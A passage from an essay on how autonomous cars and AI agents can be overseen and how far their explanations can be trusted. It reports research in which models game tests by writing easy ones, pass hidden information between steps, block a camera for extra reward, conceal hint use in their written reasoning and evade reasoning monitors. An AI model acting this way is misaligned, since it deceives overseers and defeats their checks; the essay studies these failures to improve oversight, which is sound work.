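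Waymo has since made its cars less timid. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) gives his example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would go round it even if this meant crossing a double yellow line, and Waymo's cars now do too. A car that waited behind the truck would obey the rule against crossing the line, but it would obstruct traffic and puzzle the drivers behind it.

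More assertive driving may be easier for other drivers to understand, because it is closer to how they drive. But some people had got used to how Waymos drove before. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of one, and it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. "I was taken off guard," he said. He might not have been surprised if a taxi driver had done the same. People base their expectations of a machine partly on how it behaved before, and a software update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet faster than pedestrians can adjust.

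Being assertive doesn't make driving careful either. One regular passenger liked the change but told Bindley that the cars sometimes get closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers its overall record and doesn't show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous when they became more assertive.

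### Agents that work faster than people can check

People can at least watch a car while it drives. An AI agent may edit hundreds of files or send dozens of messages before anyone has read the first one. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to check each of them. The checking would take more than eight hours. If only 1% of the actions are impossible to undo and the person checks just those, it takes five minutes. (These figures are invented too.)

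The shorter check depends on the agent sorting actions correctly. If the agent wrongly classes one in 20 of the irreversible actions as reversible, one of them will get through unchecked every hour. An action that is easy to reverse can also have effects that aren't. For instance, a person can change a file's access settings back, but can't make a stranger who has read the file forget what was in it.

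Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to keep a strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways, even though Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it thinks about ethics. Because Claude works quickly and with great skill, Anthropic also wants it to take active steps to make its work easy for people to oversee.

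Anthropic recognises that stopping to ask causes delay. On long tasks it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking someone a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic is asking Claude to give surprise a high weight when nobody can undo the result and a low weight otherwise.

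OpenAI takes a somewhat more contractual approach in the guidance for agents that it added in 2025 to its Model Spec, the public rules for its models. The agent and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy that covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, which tools it may use, and when it should check in or stop. Within that scope, OpenAI wants the agent to keep side effects small, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and tell the user about effects the user might not want.

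A user who has agreed to a scope knows roughly what to expect and can more easily tell when an agent has gone beyond it. But people then have to foresee what the agent might do. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a shared folder may not think to mention that a colleague needs the duplicates. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement to notice this. Both documents describe what the companies want and are not evidence that the models do it.

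### Rewarding only what a person would approve in advance

Developers can also train a model in a way that gives it less incentive to find plans people can't follow. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a method for this called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. It gives a step credit for everything that follows, so the value of the first step is

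*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where each *r* is a reward and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that discounts later ones. This is how a program can learn to make a sacrifice that pays off much later. It is also how it can learn to set up a trick. If an early step makes it easier to fool whoever hands out the rewards, training will strengthen that step, even if nobody understood what it was for.

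MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement made beforehand:

*r*₁ + approval of the first step.

The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes about whether a step seems useful, but she has to judge it before seeing how it turns out. A good result later earns the step no extra credit, so the program has no incentive to set up a trick unless the set-up itself looks good to her.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the model when its code passed, and the model learned to write tests so easy that bad code could pass. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their own merits. The model did not learn to do this, and more of its code was correct.

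In the second setting, a model assessed loan applications in two steps, and the reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities. The overseer tried to keep nationality from influencing the decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality from the first step to the second in a hidden form. MONA prevented this.

The third setting was a simple grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the program earned a reward for every box it pushed in. Ordinary training taught the program to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in more. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as the designers wanted.

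MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in these experiments, but the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating. The loss would be more serious in a task where the best plan is honest but hard to recognise. A Go professional who had to approve every move in advance might well have rejected move 37, and AlphaGo would then have had little chance to learn moves like it. MONA therefore sacrifices less performance the further ahead the overseer can see, and none if she recognises every good step. If she approves only familiar steps, the program stays close to her own level.

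The three experiments don't show how large that sacrifice would be in realistic work. They used short tasks with a trick the researchers already knew, so the researchers could check whether the program had learned it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If a program can write a convincing but false report in one step, the overseer may approve it.

### When to hold a machine back

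The case for restraint is strongest when a mistake would be much worse than a missed opportunity. Suppose an unusual action is an improvement with probability *p*, in which case it gains *G* compared with the expected action. Otherwise it loses *L*. It is worth taking only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

An action needs to be right more than half the time if the possible loss is the same size as the gain, and more than 99% of the time if the loss is 100 times the gain. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% shortly before losing its ring of stones, so even a superhuman program's confidence may not be enough to justify risking a loss that much larger than the gain.

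Restraint also makes errors easier to spot. If an agent normally does what people expect, a strange action gives them a reason to check it. If it often does strange things and most of them turn out well, people will learn to ignore strange actions, including the ones that are mistakes.

But someone is worse off each time the machine doesn't take the better action. In the search-and-rescue example, clearing rubble to satisfy the commander might take time that a trapped person doesn't have. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody films them. A doctor who rejects a machine's unfamiliar but better treatment will look careful, and the patient's family will probably never learn that there was an alternative.

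Approval can also give false reassurance. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a machine can use a model of what people expect to hide its goals or deceive them, as well as to be understood. Training that rewards a machine for looking reasonable may teach it to look reasonable without being careful. A person who approves hundreds of steps a day may also stop reading them. These problems don't defeat the case for restraint, but they mean someone has to check some of the approved actions in depth, including those that looked fine.

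Restraint can also be temporary. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that can perform new manoeuvres after a software update. It could introduce a few at a time and otherwise use its older, less efficient methods until people can follow the new ones. An agent could do something similar by trying an unfamiliar method on a copy of the files and letting someone compare the result with that of the usual method. It would still need permission to replace the originals.

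## Whether explanations correct people's judgement

A machine can try to explain why it took its best action when that action looks odd. If the explanation corrects people's judgement, they will blame the machine less for careful acts that looked careless, but still blame it for acts that really were careless. Most experiments have tested only the first effect.

### Four things called an explanation

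Suppose a driverless car keeps its speed past a parked van and its passenger asks why. She could get any of four answers.

| Kind of account | Example | What it gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "The car passed the van at 22 mph." | What the machine did |
| Causal explanation | "The software found nothing in the car's path, so it kept to its target speed." | What produced the action |
| Justification | "The car could tell that nobody was behind the van, so slowing down would have prevented nothing." | Why the action was right |
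| Correction | "The sensors on the roof cover the space behind the van." | What she had wrong about the machine |

Only the justification answers a charge of negligence. The causal explanation could be true even if the car was negligent, because the software would also have found nothing in its path if it had missed a child. A correction often gives the passenger the fact she needs to accept the justification. If she already thinks it is fine to keep up speed past an empty space, she only has to learn that the car could tell the space was empty. But if she thinks cars should always slow down beside vans, facts about sensors won't settle the disagreement.

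Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people who demand explanations from complex AI systems are asking for motivating reasons, which current tools can't supply. They favour asking for normative reasons instead. Similarly, an American appeals court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that we can trust a reliable system if its decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them, just as people trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

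This is convincing for one of their main examples, a program that allocates donated organs, where the important question is whether the overall pattern of allocation is fair. Negligence is harder because it depends on what the actor knew. Suppose nobody was behind the van. That is a good reason for keeping up speed, but the car couldn't have acted on it if mud on a sensor kept it from detecting that nobody was there.

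The cause of the car's action also matters, at least for predicting whether it will pass the next van safely. Suppose the sensor was clean and showed an empty space, but the software didn't use that information when it chose a speed. This pass was safe, and the car had the information to show it, but the same software would have kept its speed if a child had been there. Only a faithful explanation, one that reports the considerations that produced the action, would reveal the fault.

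An account can justify a result without being faithful to how the result was reached. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anyone can use that method to check that 95 is right, but the model had not used it.

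### Experiments with robots

Malle and Phillips (2023) state their main finding in their title, *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. Suppose a hospital robot leaves one patient waiting because another has fallen. "I was going to the other patient" explains the delay, while "Someone who has fallen needs help first" also justifies it by giving a reason to accept it. The result fits Malle's path model of blame, in which people ask whether the reason for a deliberate act was a good one.

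A robot can't reduce blame just by choosing the right kind of phrase, though. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to their own interests, other people's interests, what is good, what is logical or what is normal. The type of appeal made no significant difference when people watched the robot on video. When the robot was in the room, an appeal to what is normal reduced the responsibility people assigned to it, but only for behaviour involving liberty or oppression. These results may be compatible with Malle and Phillips' finding, because "It was the logical thing to do" sounds like a justification but gives the listener no facts with which to judge the act.

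People also seem to consider whether an explanation makes sense coming from a machine. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch re-examined experiments in which a person or a robot offered people a cookie and $2. People tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions when such a generous offer comes without a sufficient explanation. In the earlier experiments, the person or robot explained that they had eaten cookies with friends, which is a strange claim for a robot to make. Lebrun and colleagues found that people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions less when the explanation is plausible.

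*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* separated the effect of explaining from the effects of acting legibly and predictably. Explanations and legible behaviour each affected people's trust in the robot's performance and their moral trust in it. Predictable behaviour affected only trust in its performance, and none of the three had a significant effect on anxiety. This suggests that explaining a robot's behaviour can help even when the behaviour is already easy to follow.

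These experiments mostly measured trust or blame. The search-and-rescue game from the previous section also tested whether people reached the right conclusion. Chakraborti and colleagues began by asking 22 people to play the robot and explain its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most people with no length limit listed every difference between the two maps, while most who had to be brief gave only the corrections needed to prove that the route was the best. Both groups were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added a comparison with other routes.

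The 27 people who played the commander then judged the robot's plans and earned 50 points for each correct answer. Those who asked for an explanation were usually right about whether the plan was the best available, even when the explanation showed only that the plan would work and not whether a better one existed. Most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game.

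This is good evidence that people can use a true correction, but no evidence that they would notice a false one, because the robot never gave them one. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that couldn't work, but the game contained no such plan. Trust may have grown simply because the robot kept being right, and the study had no comparison group that played without explanations.

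### Cars that explain what they do

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, ran an early experiment on what a car should tell its driver. They put 64 students in a simulator whose car braked automatically for sudden obstacles. One group heard "Car is braking", which describes the action. A second heard "Obstacle ahead", which gives the reason. A third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

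The students who heard only the action drove worst, drifting over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action encourages drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. Students who heard the reason also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, giving it an average total of 24.3 points compared with 21.4.

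The driving result is weaker than it looks, because only one of six measures, drifting over the edge, showed a significant effect. Hearing the reason also made no difference to students who didn't hear the action. Koo and colleagues report that the combined message made people feel worst, but their printed averages point the opposite way on the scale they describe. The students were also still driving, so we learn more from the experiment about how people share the work with a car than about how they judge one.

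More recent research focuses on passengers. *What's Happening* (2025) presents a system that describes a car's actions. In its survey of 30 people, 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what an automated vehicle was doing, and 27 believed they would trust it considerably more if it could explain its actions. People aren't always good at predicting their own reactions, so the survey mainly shows that participants want explanations.

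*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) measured how 41 people reacted to explanations from a simulated driverless car. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they each took two sets of rides in the passenger seat. In one set, a recorded voice commented on every event as it happened. In the other, the car spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Each person rated 12 events.

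Participants found the selective messages more appropriate and much less intrusive, but they trusted the car about equally in both cases. This suggests that a car gains little by explaining everything. It doesn't show that explanations have no effect on trust, because both versions explained some events. A passenger who has just watched a pedestrian step out doesn't need to hear why the car stopped, though one who was reading a message on her phone might.

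All of this assumes the explanation is right. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that researchers have studied the design of explanations at length but know little about what happens when explanations fail. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested this with 232 people in simulated rides. When the car gave wrong explanations, people were less comfortable relying on it and rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical.

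People therefore use a car's explanations as evidence of how well it drives. This is fairly sensible, since a car that describes an empty road as blocked may have a perception problem. But separate pieces of software can produce the explanation and the driving decision. A fault in the explanation software could then make careful driving look careless, and fluent explanations could presumably hide poor driving.

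### Explaining a fast action afterwards

Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a University of Michigan study that compared explanations given at different times to people in a simulated automated car on city, highway and country roads. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that explanations build trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions" and that later ones "don't seem to do much".

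Explaining an action beforehand works for a decision such as taking another route round an accident, which is the example DBusiness gives. It doesn't work in an emergency, when the action depends most on a fast reaction. A car doing 10 m/s that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 1.7 seconds, while a sentence such as "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes two or three seconds to say. If the car waited even one second to warn its passengers, it would travel another 10 metres, which is most of the 13 metres that quick reactions saved it in the earlier comparison.

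An explanation given after an action can leave out what an observer can infer from watching it. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that a person who sees a robot drive through a passage she thought was blocked can work out for herself that it was clear. But she can infer only that the action was possible, not how risky it was. When a car passes a van and nothing happens, she can't tell whether the car had detected that the space was empty or was lucky, so the explanation still has to cover the risk.

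For longer tasks, a machine can explain as it goes. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a voice assistant helping a man get ready for work on a day when several things have changed. It waits until he is about to make coffee to tell him there are no beans, and until he needs to call a taxi to tell him his car has broken down. In tests with a simulated rover, people found explanations in instalments less mentally demanding than one long explanation, and preferred them.

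One version of this method explains only the next action, on the assumption that people won't go back and judge the earlier ones. That assumption may be reasonable while people are busy, but it fails once something has gone wrong, because they then go over everything that led up to it. Another version suits questions of negligence better because it checks that later instalments of the explanation won't make an earlier action look wrong again. This version requires more computation, and the machine has to prepare all the instalments in advance.

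A car could also correct passengers' beliefs before it sets off, with a short introduction to how quickly it brakes and what its sensors cover. A close pass later would then need less explanation. But the driver behind and the parent on the pavement wouldn't hear the introduction. It would also describe what the car can usually do, while a charge of negligence concerns what the car could have done at that moment. And if people blame machines more when they think them capable, the introduction might increase blame after a collision.

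### When a persuasive account is false

Babic and colleagues describe how a popular tool called LIME produces explanations of another program's decisions. Suppose a complex program refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a much simpler formula that also refuses Steve, then presents the formula's weights as the explanation, for instance that he would have got the loan with a higher income. It builds a different formula for Stacey, because a formula that simple can match the complex program in one case but not in every case.

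Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. That seems a little harsh if Steve only wants to know what to change, because a formula that is accurate for people like him may show him. The formula would be poor evidence in an investigation, since it describes a program that did not make the decision. *Justifiability and AI* also warns that people become more disillusioned with a system when they learn that its explanation was not faithful.

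Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks more trustworthy than an explanation produced afterwards. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

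They also trained models on tasks where an unintended trick earned full reward. The models learned to use the trick more than 99% of the time. In most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, and some wrote elaborate arguments for the wrong answers that the trick rewarded. A person who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had made an honest mistake.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and argued sensibly for each answer. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. It is encouraging that the better models rarely contradicted themselves,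 although a consistently biased model would also pass this test.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was difficult enough to require written steps. Monitoring could become less reliable as models learn to do more without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. This makes an AI agent's own account less useful as evidence to someone investigating its mistake.

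People don't reliably notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people answered questions with advice from an AI system, and explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a language model in an experiment with 308 participants.

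Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the system gave its sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources let people check the answer against something other than the explanation, and inconsistencies give them a reason to check. Making explanations smoother may therefore remove one of the few clues people have that an answer is wrong.

### What a plausible account is worth

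We can calculate how far a plausible account should change an observer's mind. Suppose that 90% of a machine's odd-looking acts are justified. When an act was justified, the machine produces a plausible account 95% of the time. When it wasn't, it still produces one 80% of the time. (These figures are invented.) After hearing a plausible account, the probability that the act was justified is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91.

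The account has raised the observer's confidence from 90% to 91%. It sounds good, but it would usually have sounded good anyway.

Now suppose somebody checks each account against the machine's records, and only 10% of the unjustified acts have an account that survives. If the share for justified acts stays the same as before, the probability rises to about 99%. The table shows the results for 1,000 odd-looking acts.

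| | Account only has to sound plausible | Account also has to match the records |
|---|---|---|
| Justified acts with an acceptable account | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Unjustified acts with an acceptable account | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Chance that an act with an acceptable account was justified | 91% | 99% |
| Chance that an act without one was justified | 69% | 33% |

The last row shows a second benefit of checking accounts against the records. When accounts only have to sound plausible, an act without an acceptable one is still more likely than not to have been justified. When they also have to match the records, only a third of the acts without an acceptable account were justified, so the lack of one is a serious reason for suspicion, though not proof.

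After a collision, the starting probability is different. In the earlier example of the fleet whose cameras sometimes failed, the cameras were working in only one collision in three. If we start from a one in three chance that the car's speed was justified, a plausible account raises it to only 37%, while one that matches the records raises it to 83%. An unchecked account is therefore least conclusive after a collision, when people most want an answer.

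Better communication can even make accounts less informative. If a new version of the machine produces a plausible account 99% of the time whether or not its act was justified, hearing one leaves the observer's estimate unchanged at 90%, though she may well feel better informed. An account is useful as evidence only if the machine would have had trouble producing it after a careless act.

### Making accounts checkable

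Recording what the machine sensed is the most direct way to make a false account harder to produce. The recording has to include the original camera images and other sensor data, because a log entry of "no object detected" comes from the same software that may have missed the object. Another program or a person can then look for the child independently. The record should also include the machine's timestamped predictions and planned path, so that nobody can supply a better reason once the outcome is known.

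Someone outside the company must be able to use the record. Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision gave the car's speeds and a comparison with a modelled human driver, but the public can't check the comparison. Unlike a regulator with the full records, its readers are in roughly the same position as the observer in the worked example who has only a plausible story.

Records of what the machine sensed don't show which information it used. Investigators can test that by rerunning the same software on altered data. Suppose a company claims that its car kept its speed because the space behind the van was clear. An investigator deletes the sensor data for that space and replays the approach. If the car now slows down, the result supports the claim. If it still keeps its speed, the company's explanation is false, even though the space was clear.

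Chen and colleagues used the same logic when they added and removed hints. The test needs the exact software version that was running at the time. Small differences in timing can change the result, so one replay may not be enough. The test also covers only the factors the investigator thinks of changing.

For an AI agent, the equivalent record is a list of the files it opened and the commands it ran. This list can disprove a claim that the agent tested its work by showing that it never ran a test. The agent's motive is harder to establish, but a charge of negligence often doesn't depend on motive. If an agent deleted a folder without looking for a backup, the record shows that lapse regardless of what the agent was trying to achieve.

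Some accounts are arguments rather than claims about events, and logs are less helpful with those. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a language model to write solutions that others can check. They used grade-school maths problems and repeated a cycle of two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
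2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the tricks that fooled it last time stop working. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time took no part in the training, but they also became better at judging the helpful solutions, apparently because their difficulties were similar enough to the small model's.

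When the researchers instead rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it gave more of them, but its solutions were harder to follow. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people checking these solutions made nearly twice as many errors. The prover trained to be checkable was less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The loss is similar to the longer trip the robot makes when it takes the expected route in the search-and-rescue game.

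Dividing the work between two models might avoid the tax. One could solve the problem by any method, and a second could learn to rewrite the solution so that others can check it. The rewritten solution would not be a faithful explanation, because it wouldn't describe how the first model found the answer. That hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on its origin, but it matters in a negligence case because the argument rests on premises about what the machine knew, and those have to come from the records.

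This training has two other limitations. The researchers could reward the prover for being correct because they knew the right answer to every problem, but nobody has an answer key for sepsis doses or for whether a particular close pass was careful. The method also trains a model to present wrong solutions convincingly. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so a company using this method would have to make sure that the sneaky role never reached its customers.

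Few passengers will replay a sensor log or study a proof. They will rely on an auditor who has, as people who take paracetamol rely on trials and regulators. The auditor could also replace the invented percentages in the worked example with measured ones. In a simulator, the auditor could disable a sensor, let the machine behave carelessly, and count how often the machine's account still passed the check. If 10 of 100 such accounts passed, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. Even at 18%, an account that passed would raise the observer's confidence from 90% to about 98%.
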